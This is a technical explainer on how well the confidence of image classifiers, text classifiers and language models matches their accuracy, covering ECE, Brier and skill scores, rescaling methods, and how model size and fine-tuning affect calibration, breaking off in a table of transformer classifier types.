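# Calibration of Discriminative, Generative and Code Language Models, and the Effect of Scale

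## What it means for a model's confidence to match its correctness

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence in its outputs and how often those outputs are correct. The idea comes from forecasting. Suppose a weather model gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days. If rain falls on about seventy of them, the model is well calibrated at that level of confidence. If rain falls on only forty, the model is overconfident, and if it falls on ninety, the model is underconfident. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024; presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2025) describes how a person might use such forecasts, picking up a hat when the chance of rain is 20%, an umbrella when it is higher, and taking the bus when it is higher still. The paper argues for the same graded response to computer-written code.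 A team could accept high-confidence code after a light review, read medium-confidence code carefully and throw out the rest, but only if the model's confidence matches how often its code is correct.

Written as a formula, perfect calibration is the condition

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A model's confidence matches its correctness when, among all the outputs with confidence p, a share p is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The condition applies to collections of outputs, so a single right or wrong answer does not show whether a confidence of 0.8 was accurate.

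The formula leaves two things unspecified, and experiments differ on both. The first is how to measure confidence. A classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, computes a probability for every label, and its confidence is usually the probability of the label it picks. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computes a probability for each token, which can be combined in several ways. The sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, and the average token probability is their mean. The difference between them grows with length, so the same output can have low confidence by one measure and high confidence by the other. For example, twenty tokens at 0.95 each have a product of about 0.36 and a mean of 0.95. Researchers can also prompt the model to write out a probability that its answer is right (stated confidence),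 or show it its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability of the token "True" (true/false probability).

Calibration also depends on what counts as correct. This is easy to decide for a label, which either matches the right one or doesn't. A program can be judged by whether it exactly matches a reference solution or by whether it passes a set of tests. A program that differs from the reference only in a variable name fails the first check but passes the second. Changing the criterion changes the accuracy, and therefore the calibration, even though the confidence values stay the same. For example, Spiess and colleagues found that a large code model was well calibrated on single tokens, but much less so on whether the finished line passed its tests.

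### Discriminative and generative

"Discriminative" and "generative" each have a precise statistical meaning and a newer, looser one, and papers on calibration use both. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) defined a generative classifier as one that learns the joint probability P(x, y) of an input x and its label y, then uses Bayes' rule to obtain the probability of the label given the input. A discriminative classifier learns that probability, P(y|x), directly. For example, a generative spam filter might assign a joint probability of 3 in a billion to an email and the label "spam", and 1 in a billion to the same email and the label "not spam". Dividing 3 by the total of 4 gives a 75% probability of spam. A discriminative filter would arrive at 75% without estimating how likely such an email was.

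Ng and Jordan compared the accuracy of logistic regression (discriminative) and naive Bayes (generative). They showed that logistic regression has lower error given enough data, while naive Bayes can get close to its own, higher error limit with far fewer examples. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Its discriminative model is an encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, with a layer on top that outputs P(y|x). One of its generative models is a small language model trained on texts with the label placed in front. To classify a new text, this model computes how probable the text is after each candidate label and chooses the label that gives the highest probability.

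In the loose sense, "discriminative" and "generative" describe whether a model outputs labels or text. In *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) contrast large language models with "discriminative models" because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the length of a text, whereas a classifier chooses from a short list. They add that differently worded texts can mean the same thing. This directly affects confidence, because a model that splits its probability evenly between "Paris" and "It is Paris" gives each answer a sequence probability of at most 0.5, even if it gives no probability to anything else.

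The two senses usually coincide, but they can differ. A language model that picks one of four letters in a multiple-choice test is generative by training but outputs a label, as a discriminative model does. It is safer to classify a model by its training, because training determines what the model assigns probabilities to.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) uses "generative" and "discriminative" to describe ways of obtaining confidence from the same language model, rather than types of model. Its generative methods sample several more answers and count how many support a given claim. Its discriminative methods prompt the model to judge the claim, either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. Both kinds of method are applied to text generators, so a finding about "discriminative confidence" in this sense is a finding about text generators.

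### ECE, Brier score and skill score on ten outputs

Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so a finite experiment seldom has enough outputs at exactly 0.83 to check the formula there. The standard remedy is to sort outputs into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, compares accuracy with mean confidence in each bin and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs:

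ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here b runs over the bins, n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N the number in all. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both. A Brier score means little by itself, though, because it depends on how many outputs are correct. The skill score therefore compares it with a reference, the score of a forecaster who always answers with the base rate r, the overall share of correct outputs. That forecaster is off by 1 − r on a share r of the outputs and by r on the rest, and r(1 − r)² + (1 − r)r² simplifies to r(1 − r). So

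Skill = (r(1 − r) − Brier) / r(1 − r)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, the base-rate forecaster 0, and anything worse than the base rate is negative.

In an invented example of ten outputs, five have a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are correct. The other five have a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, and each bin has half the weight, so the ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, the high-confidence outputs contribute 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.85 and the low-confidence outputs contribute 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40, so the score is 2.25 / 10 = 0.225. The base rate is 0.6, so the reference score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the skill score is 0.015 / 0.24, or about 0.06.

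Skill scores in hard forecasting problems are often small. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the data journalism site 538 scored about 0.13 on World Cup matches.

Suppose next that we replace all ten confidence values with 0.6. All ten outputs then fall into one bin, where the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is exactly zero. Calibration is perfect by that measure, but the confidence values can't help anyone decide which outputs to check. This is the base-rate trap. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2019) gives the example of a classifier with two equally common labels that always returns a confidence of 0.5. The skill score reveals the problem because it is zero by construction when every confidence equals the overall accuracy.

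The constant 0.6 lacks ranking ability, meaning that it doesn't separate correct outputs from wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking ability is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Geng and colleagues call this relative confidence, and use absolute confidence for what calibration concerns. A model can have good calibration without good ranking ability, and vice versa. The table below shows four different sets of confidence values for the same ten outputs, six correct and four wrong.

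| Confidence values | ECE | Brier | Skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 for five outputs, 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Base rate: 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 for every correct output, 0.1 for every wrong one | 0.46 | 0.298 | −0.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 in place of 0.9, and 0.4 in place of 0.6 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

The third set ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated. The fourth has the same ECE as the base-rate forecaster, so only the other columns show that it carries information.

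The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) proves that the score is the sum of the average squared calibration gap and the variance in outcomes that remains among outputs with the same confidence. In the original set, the squared gaps average 0.025 and the remaining variance is 0.200, for a total of 0.225. Changing the confidence values from 0.9 to 0.8 and from 0.6 to 0.4 removes the 0.025, but reducing the 0.200 requires better separation.

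Real models' confidence can also have a low ECE because it stays near the base rate. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several sources of confidence on 842 test questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly. After rescaling, stated confidence had a lower ECE than a signal based on consensus in the models' behaviour. It achieved this by staying near the base rate, and in nine of the ten experimental cells it never went above 0.50. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore have favoured stated confidence, even though the consensus signal had the best Brier score of the signals compared and about twice the resolution, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

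### How a rise in accuracy alone can lower ECE

The ten outputs have a mean confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.6. The difference, 0.15, is also the ECE, and this is no accident. Without the absolute-value bars, the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted and added up over all bins, come to the overall mean confidence minus the overall accuracy. With the bars, negative gaps can no longer cancel positive ones, so the sum can only stay the same or grow. Hence

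ECE ≥ |mean confidence − accuracy|

with equality when every bin errs in the same direction. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, derives the bound in this way, from the triangle inequality.

When bins err in opposite directions, mean confidence can equal accuracy even though the ECE is high. Suppose five outputs have a confidence of 0.9 and three are correct, while another five have a confidence of 0.5 and four are correct. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, but each bin is off by 0.3, so the ECE is 0.3. Putting all ten outputs in one bin would reduce the ECE to zero. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests commercial language models, warns that ECE is sensitive to the number of bins. It also reports the signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence, negative for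 underconfidence, and doesn't require bins.

Wenger and colleagues derive the bound differently, by separating the confidence a classifier places on its wrong answers from the amount by which its confidence in right answers falls short of 1. In the first set of ten, the four wrong outputs have confidences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 2.7. The six correct ones fall short of 1 by a total of 1.2. The difference is 1.5, or 0.15 per output, the same figure as before. Average confidence matches accuracy when the total confidence on wrong answers equals the total shortfall on right ones, so a calibrated model can still be confident in some of its mistakes. For example, a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on a tenth of the outputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.9.

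The inequality means that a larger model can have a lower ECE than a smaller one simply because it is more accurate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work this out in detail in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. Suppose a small model has a confidence of 0.9 in every answer and an accuracy of 50%, so its ECE is 0.4. A larger model with the same confidence in every answer is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is 0.1. The ECE is three quarters lower, although the confidence values are the same. In general, with a constant confidence q and an accuracy a below it, ECE = q − a, so the ECE falls by as much as accuracy rises. The Brier score also falls, from 0.41 to 0.17. AUROC stays at 0.5 because a constant confidence cannot rank correct answers above incorrect ones. The skill score rises from −0.64 to −0.06, but with constant confidence it can never exceed zero.

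Constant confidence is an extreme case, and Yang and colleagues relax it. They suppose that two models have the same spread of confidence on their correct answers, with mean μ₁, and the same spread on their wrong answers, with mean μ₀. Then, as long as every bin stays overconfident,

ECE = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

which falls as accuracy a rises. With μ₁ = 0.9 and μ₀ = 0.8, going from 50% to 70% accuracy cuts the ECE from 0.35 to 0.17. They offer this as a limiting case, not as a description of real models, and the condition about overconfidence is essential: once accuracy overtakes confidence, more accuracy makes the ECE worse. Still, it is enough to show that a lower ECE in a larger model has two possible explanations. The confidence values may have become better, or the model may simply be right more often at the old level of confidence. Telling them apart takes at least the accuracy and the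 mean confidence, printed beside the ECE.

By the same arithmetic, a small model can have a low ECE while being wrong more than half the time. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026), a network with 22,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) was right 41.7% of the time at a mean confidence of 0.425, and had an ECE of 0.013. A network with 1.2 million parameters was right about 72% of the time at a mean confidence of 0.83, and had an ECE of 0.110. The paper attributes the small network's low ECE to the near match between its two averages, and suggests that it was probably not reliable bin by bin. This seems too pessimistic. Matching averages don't guarantee a low ECE, as the example with gaps of 0.3 in both directions shows. An ECE of 0.013 means that confidence was close to accuracy in the typical bin, so the small network was fairly well calibrated.

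### Log loss and rescaling

There is a reason to expect calibrated probabilities from neural networks in the first place. Most classifiers and nearly all language models learn by minimising log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually occurred. Suppose that in a certain situation an outcome occurs 70% of the time, and the model gives it probability q. The expected loss, with natural logarithms, is

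−0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

The expected log loss is 0.76 for q = 0.9, 0.69 for q = 0.5 and 0.61 for q = 0.7. Exaggerating the probability reduces the loss when the outcome occurs, but the much larger loss in the 30% of cases when it doesn't outweighs that gain. Vagueness also increases the expected loss. The slope is zero only at q = 0.7, so the true probability is the unique best answer. More generally, expected log loss is at its minimum if and only if the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities, which Guo and colleagues cite as a standard result. The Brier score has the same property, but ECE doesn't, because always predicting the base rate scores as well as predicting the true probabilities.

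The argument is about expectations over unlimited fresh data, but training uses a finite set of examples, and Guo and colleagues found that classifiers trained on log loss can still end up overconfident. Language models have a further gap between confidence and correctness because their loss scores predictions of the next token. If writers complete a sentence with a popular misconception 60% of the time, then 0.6 is the calibrated probability of those words, not the probability that the misconception is true.

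Poorly calibrated confidence can be corrected after training, using outputs whose correctness is known. The two common methods both adjust the logit of a confidence c, which is ln(c / (1 − c)), and convert the result back into a probability with the inverse function σ. Platt scaling replaces c with σ(a × logit(c) + b), where a and b are fitted by logistic regression on those outputs. Temperature scaling replaces c with σ(logit(c) / T), where the temperature T is the only adjustable number. In a classifier with many labels, it divides the raw scores of all labels by the same T.

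The extra number lets Platt scaling calibrate the ten outputs. With a = 1 and b = −0.81, it changes 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4, which gives the calibrated set in the last row of the table. Temperature scaling cannot do this because, as Shen proves, a confidence above 0.5 stays above 0.5 at any temperature. A temperature of 2 lowers 0.9 to 0.75, and higher temperatures bring it closer to 0.5. Temperature scaling therefore cannot correct a model that is right 40% of the time when its confidence is 0.6.

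Neither method changes the order of the outputs as long as a is positive, so AUROC stays at 0.71. If the raw confidence is unrelated to correctness, the best Platt fit maps every value to the base rate, and the ECE drops to about zero.

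## Discriminative classifiers of images and text as they grew

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two labels. Guo and colleagues tested the much larger image classifiers of 2017 and found most of them overconfident. That result started a long argument about whether larger classifiers are worse calibrated. In the experiments below, confidence is the probability a classifier assigns to the label it chooses.

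### LeNet, ResNet and the effect of capacity

Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer LeNet from 1998 with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016. Both classified CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's mean confidence was close to its accuracy. ResNet was more accurate, but its mean confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Its ECE was 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet.

The two networks differ in more than size, so Guo and colleagues also varied one property at a time. They made a ResNet deeper while keeping 64 filters in each layer (a filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image), and made a 14-layer ResNet wider by adding filters. ECE grew substantially in both cases. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, raised the ECE of a 6-layer network while slightly improving its accuracy. Increasing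 weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept lowering the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet well past the amount that was best for accuracy. Designers at the time were building deeper and wider networks with more batch normalisation and less weight decay, and Guo and colleagues associate all of these trends with higher ECE but do not claim to have shown that they caused it.

They then applied temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on separate validation data. The table gives some of their results.

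| Classifier | Dataset | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| DenseNet, 161 layers | ImageNet | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| TreeLSTM | Movie reviews, two labels | 0.066 | 0.018 |
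| Deep averaging network | 20 News | 0.080 | 0.041 |

On CIFAR-100, the large network's ECE was more than three times the small one's before correction and lower than the small one's afterward. The large network was overconfident overall, and a correction with a single parameter could remove nearly all of the excess confidence. More flexible methods that adjust each label separately did no better on the image datasets.

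### How a network overfits the loss

Guo and colleagues trace the overconfidence to log loss. Early in training, the loss falls largely because the network classifies more of the training images correctly. A large network eventually classifies almost all of them correctly, but the loss is still above zero. A correct label with a probability of 0.9 contributes −ln(0.9), or 0.11, while the same label at 0.99 contributes only 0.01. Training therefore keeps increasing the network's confidence. This can happen without changing any predictions, because multiplying all the raw scores by the same number above 1 keeps the same top label and moves its probability towards 1.

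A classifier can overfit the loss without losing accuracy, because high confidence in wrong predictions on new images sharply increases the test loss. For example, a classifier with two labels might get every training image and 80% of test images right, with the same confidence in every prediction. If its confidence rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the training loss falls from 0.22 to 0.01, but the test loss rises from 0.50 to 0.93 and the test ECE rises from 0 to 0.19. Test accuracy stays at 80%.

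Real training curves look similar. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet and reduced the size of each training step after 250 passes through the training data. Test error and test loss both dropped at that point. The test loss then rose again as the predicted probabilities got worse, while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

On this account, temperature scaling works so well because dividing the raw scores by T undoes the multiplication. The account also suggests that overconfidence should be expected when a network passes many times over a training set that it can fit completely. Greater capacity makes a complete fit easier, while weight decay limits extreme confidence because large raw scores tend to need large weights.

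### Vision transformers, and size within one family

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families, nearly all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million images with 1,000 labels. The Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, two families that don't use sliding filters, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. ViT cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words, while MLP-Mixer uses simpler layers. BiT, a family of ResNets pretrained on large image collections, also had low ECE before temperature scaling. After scaling, it was less well calibrated than ViT and MLP-Mixer, and its results matched what Guo and colleagues had found for ResNets.

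A newer design could therefore be both more accurate and better calibrated than an older one. Within most families, though, larger models had slightly higher ECE, and temperature scaling made this trend easier to see. For example, a large ViT had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, while a smaller one had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010. The exception was ResNeXt-WSL, a family pretrained on social media images with hashtags as labels. Its larger models had both lower error and lower ECE, across sizes from 88 million to 829 million parameters.

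A difference of 0.007 is small compared with the noise in ECE. Minderer and colleagues sorted 40,000 test images into 100 bins of 400. If a bin's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy will be off by about 0.016 on average by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap between confidence and accuracy. They show that this error tends to be larger for less accurate models, and that the relation between ECE and accuracy among BiT models changes direction with the number of bins. Because the noise raises the ECE of small models more, it can't explain why large ones did worse. Still, the effect of size on familiar images is too slight to matter much in practice. When users could reject low-confidence predictions for a fixed penalty, the largest BiT had a lower total penalty than the smallest at rejection rates up to 70%, despite its higher ECE.

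The effect of size reversed on unfamiliar images. Minderer and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-C, a set of images with blur, pixelation and other damage at five levels of severity. ECE generally rose with severity, but more slowly for larger models, and in most families the larger models were better calibrated on badly damaged images.

The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. The smallest BiT had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after pretraining on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. Longer pretraining lowered another BiT's error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. Minderer and colleagues conclude that architecture strongly affects calibration, although they only speculate about which part of it is responsible.

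### Underconfident image classifiers in 2025

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, repeated the ImageNet tests with newer networks and found that three designs with extensive pretraining, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older ViT had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Because ConvNeXt was underconfident, its higher accuracy at a given level of confidence increased its ECE. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the ViT. The error was again mostly in the overall level of confidence, which was too low in the newer networks.

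Underconfidence also made the newer networks look better calibrated on unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 because their accuracy dropped towards their low confidence, while the ECE of three older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Minderer and colleagues had seen the same effect in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their study trained with label smoothing. This technique lowers the target probability of the right label from 1 to, say, 0.95 and spreads the rest over the other labels, so the network no longer gains by approaching certainty. They argued that such a model's confidence happens to match its accuracy when images are degraded by a certain amount, and that the model is not better calibrated in general. Label smoothing is therefore a plausible cause of the newer networks' underconfidence, but Hekler and colleagues did not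 separate the effects of architecture, pretraining and training technique. They also tested only one size of each design, so their results provide little evidence about scale.

The pattern did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the designs on ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retina images. Convolutional networks, old and new, had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy. When they corrupted the skin images, ECE rose along with error, as it had in older networks.

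Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, training 420 classifiers on eight tasks, with images ranging from photographs of animals to mammograms. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. This doesn't contradict the BiT results, which compared different amounts of pretraining rather than pretraining with none. But Roschewitz and colleagues mostly used different architectures for the fine-tuned classifiers and those trained from scratch, which may explain some of the difference in calibration.

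### BERT and RoBERTa

Text classification also moved to pretraining. Researchers took an encoder such as BERT, which had learned to fill in missing words in a large body of text, and fine-tuned it on labelled examples. They later built classifiers of source code the same way. Fine-tuning uses log loss on a dataset that is small for such a model, so Guo and colleagues' account suggests that the resulting classifiers would be overconfident.

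Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found little miscalibration on familiar text. They compared BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, against two older models without pretraining, DA (about 380,000 parameters) and ESIM (about 4 million). The paper lists 110 million parameters each for BERT and RoBERTa. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), whether two questions mean the same (QQP), and which of four continuations of a sentence is most plausible (SWAG). They then tested each model on a harder dataset for the same task, without further training. The table gives the ECE on the familiar dataset first, then the ECE on the new one.

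| Model | SNLI, then MNLI | QQP, then TwitterPPDB | SWAG, then HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 0.010, 0.088 | 0.034, 0.098 | 0.060, 0.404 |
| ESIM | 0.013, 0.128 | 0.037, 0.084 | 0.070, 0.196 |
| BERT | 0.025, 0.070 | 0.027, 0.085 | 0.025, 0.126 |
| RoBERTa | 0.019, 0.036 | 0.023, 0.096 | 0.018, 0.119 |

ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which helps to separate better confidence from higher accuracy alone. On SWAG, ESIM was right 52.1% of the time with an ECE of 0.070, so its mean confidence was at most 59.1%. RoBERTa, the larger model, was right 82.5% of the time, and the same bound puts its mean confidence at 80.7% or more. Its confidence was therefore more than 20 points higher than ESIM's and still close to its accuracy, which is a real success in calibration. The comparison on HellaSWAG is less impressive. RoBERTa's ECE was 0.076 lower than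 ESIM's, but its accuracy was almost 10 points higher, so greater accuracy at a similar level of confidence could account for the whole difference.

These experiments can't isolate the effect of size, because the encoders also differ from the older models in architecture and pretraining. But they show that a model with over a hundred million parameters can be fine-tuned without becoming badly overconfident.

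Temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's ECE to between 0.008 and 0.009 on all three familiar datasets, but only from 0.119 to 0.112 on HellaSWAG. Label smoothing lowered ECE on HellaSWAG to 0.021 but raised it on SWAG from 0.018 to 0.088. As with images, label smoothing lowered confidence everywhere, which helped only where accuracy was low.

### Confidence during fine-tuning

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and T5, a model that reads one text and writes another, on four tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), inference between sentences (MNLI), and identifying the topics of news articles (AG News) and of questions (Yahoo). The models filled a blank in a template with a word that stood for a label. T5 was pretrained as a generative model,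 but this fine-tuning trained it to predict labels from inputs, as a discriminative classifier does.

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence at intervals during training and describe two phases. At first, both rise, and the ECE goes up or down depending on which rises faster. Later, accuracy levels off but confidence keeps climbing, so the ECE grows. Guo and colleagues saw the same overfitting of the loss in ResNets. Mean confidence in wrong predictions rose throughout training. The problem seems to come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) reports that RoBERTa is well calibrated at its original task, filling in missing words, and argues that full fine-tuning discards useful pretrained features.

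Chen and colleagues also tested four sizes of T5, up to 3 billion parameters, and six of RoBERTa. On SST-2 and MNLI, larger T5 models were much more accurate and had lower ECE. On Yahoo, accuracy plateaued in both families, and further increases in size raised confidence and ECE. Larger models were more confident in their wrong predictions on every dataset. Confidence rose with size, so the change in ECE depended on whether accuracy rose faster.

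A related experiment kept the pretrained model fixed and trained only small added modules, called adapters. Larger adapters hardly changed accuracy but raised confidence and ECE. Adding trainable capacity can therefore cause overconfidence even when the pretrained model stays the same size.

### Why the two studies of text classifiers disagree

Desai and Durrett concluded that fine-tuned encoders are calibrated on familiar data, but Chen and colleagues call that conclusion questionable. In the earlier study, RoBERTa had an ECE of 0.019 on SNLI. In the later one, its mean confidence on MNLI, a similar task, was 96.2% but its accuracy was 85.9%, which implies an ECE of at least 0.10.

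Training length is the most likely reason the two studies' results differ. Desai and Durrett trained for at most three passes through the data, stopping earlier if results on development data called for it. Chen and colleagues followed training on MNLI for 225,000 steps, which, with 373,000 training examples, is more than three passes at any batch size above five. Their curves show that longer training can turn a modest ECE into a large one with the same model and data. The studies' different datasets and fine-tuning methods may also contribute. The number of bins, 10 in one study and 100 in the other, can't explain a ten-point difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

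The dispute is partly about what calibration means. Chen and colleagues attribute the low ECE in the earlier study to high accuracy combined with uniformly high confidence, and they treat high confidence in wrong predictions as evidence of a fault. But even a perfectly calibrated model can be confident in some of its mistakes, and that confidence can rise along with its accuracy. The criticism is sound when applied to ranking ability, where high confidence in mistakes does matter. On MNLI, RoBERTa's mean confidence was 97.6% when it was right and 87.4% when it was wrong, so it gives users little warning of an error.

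In Chen and colleagues' experiment, temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE on MNLI to 0.009, close to the values Desai and Durrett obtained after rescaling.

Chen and colleagues also qualify the finding that calibration gets worse on unfamiliar text, showing that the difficulty of the text can matter more than its unfamiliarity. They trained RoBERTa on a difficult sentiment dataset and tested it on easier Amazon product reviews. Mean confidence rose from 94.6% to 97.8%, but accuracy rose more, from 78.6% to 85.5%, and the ECE fell from 0.171 to 0.125.

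According to *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023), Dan and Roth found in 2021 that smaller pretrained transformers gave more reliable predictions. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results on Yahoo, where extra capacity had stopped improving accuracy, but not with their results on SST-2 and MNLI, where accuracy was still rising with T5 model size.

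## Discriminative and generative text classifiers trained on the same data

Fine-tuned encoders such as BERT are discriminative. To see whether discriminative training affects calibration, researchers can train a generative classifier on the same examples and compare the two. The classic comparison, by Ng and Jordan, measured accuracy on 15 datasets, averaged over 1,000 random train-test splits. On most of the datasets, naive Bayes, which is generative, was more accurate with few training examples, and logistic regression, which is discriminative, was more accurate with many. On a few datasets, mostly very small ones, logistic regression never caught up.

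Logistic regression and naive Bayes both give each feature of the input, such as the presence of a certain word, a weight and add up the weights to choose between two labels. In Ng and Jordan's analysis, logistic regression finds the best possible weights with unlimited data, so naive Bayes can at most equal it. But logistic regression has to fit all the weights together, and the number of examples this takes can grow in proportion to n, the number of features. Naive Bayes estimates each weight separately by counting, and under certain conditions on the data, it gets close to its own lowest error after a number of examples proportional to log n. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log n.

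These results are about choosing the right label. Naive Bayes can do that and still give the label a badly wrong probability.

### Counting the same evidence several times

Naive Bayes treats features as independent once the label is known. Suppose half of all emails are spam, and a certain word is three times as common in spam as in other mail. The odds that an email with this word is spam are 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. Now suppose the word occurs only in a four-word stock phrase, and the other three words occur nowhere else. Those three words add no information, so the probability is still 0.75. But naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 3 for each of the four words, which gives odds of 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.99.

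Logistic regression avoids this error because it minimises log loss on the labels. It adjusts the four weights together until emails with the phrase get a spam probability of 0.75. Both methods label these emails as spam, so their accuracy is the same. Their labels differ when an email also contains a word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail. The true odds of spam are then 3 to 10, but naive Bayes estimates them as 81 to 10 and chooses the wrong label.

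Naive Bayes can count the same evidence more than once, because additional words in a text don't always bring new information. Bennett (2000), in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates*, presented evidence that its probabilities therefore approach 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, also found that naive Bayes pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. They trained it and logistic regression on the same 4,000 examples for each of eight two-label problems, so their experiment directly compares the calibration of the two classifiers Ng and Jordan studied. Logistic regression was well calibrated before any rescaling, and rescaling didn't help it on most problems.

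In *Perplexed Bayes Classifier*, Carlos (2015) measured how the error grows with the number of features. He trained naive Bayes to predict gender from 6,354 names and tested it on another 1,590. The table gives the root mean squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies, before and after a correction.

| Features | Accuracy | Gap, naive Bayes | Gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
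| 6 | 71.5% | 0.016 | 0.069 |
| 12 | 81.5% | 0.093 | 0.043 |
| 21 | 85.7% | 0.173 | 0.049 |
| 24 | 84.5% | 0.164 | 0.064 |

Increasing the number of features from 6 to 21 made the classifier much more accurate but also raised its calibration error more than tenfold. With about 24 features, its confidence was above 0.9 for 1,474 of the 1,590 names, and 88% of those predictions were correct. It was right about half the time on the remaining 116 names.

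Carlos's correction takes a root of the product of probabilities, so that each feature has less weight. In the email example, the fourth root of 81 brings the odds back to 3. The correction is equivalent to temperature scaling, so the predicted labels stay the same. It worked well with many features but was harmful with six, where naive Bayes was already well calibrated.

### Five kinds of transformer trained from scratch

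A transformer models how words depend on each other, so a generative transformer need not have this flaw. Kasa and colleagues trained five kinds of transformer on the same labelled texts without pretraining, and only one of them, the encoder, is strictly discriminative.

| Model | What it learns to predict | How it scores the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The label, from the text | An output layer computes P(y\|x) for all labels at once |
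| Masked model | Hidden tokens (15% of the total), from the tokens around them | It reads the text followed by "The label is" and a blank, and computes the probability of each label in the blank |
| Autoregressive, label first | Each token of the text, from the label and the tokens before it | It computes the probability of the text once for each label, and Bayes' rule converts the results |
| Autoregressive, label last | Each token, from the tokens before it, with the label at the end | It computes the probability of each label after the text |
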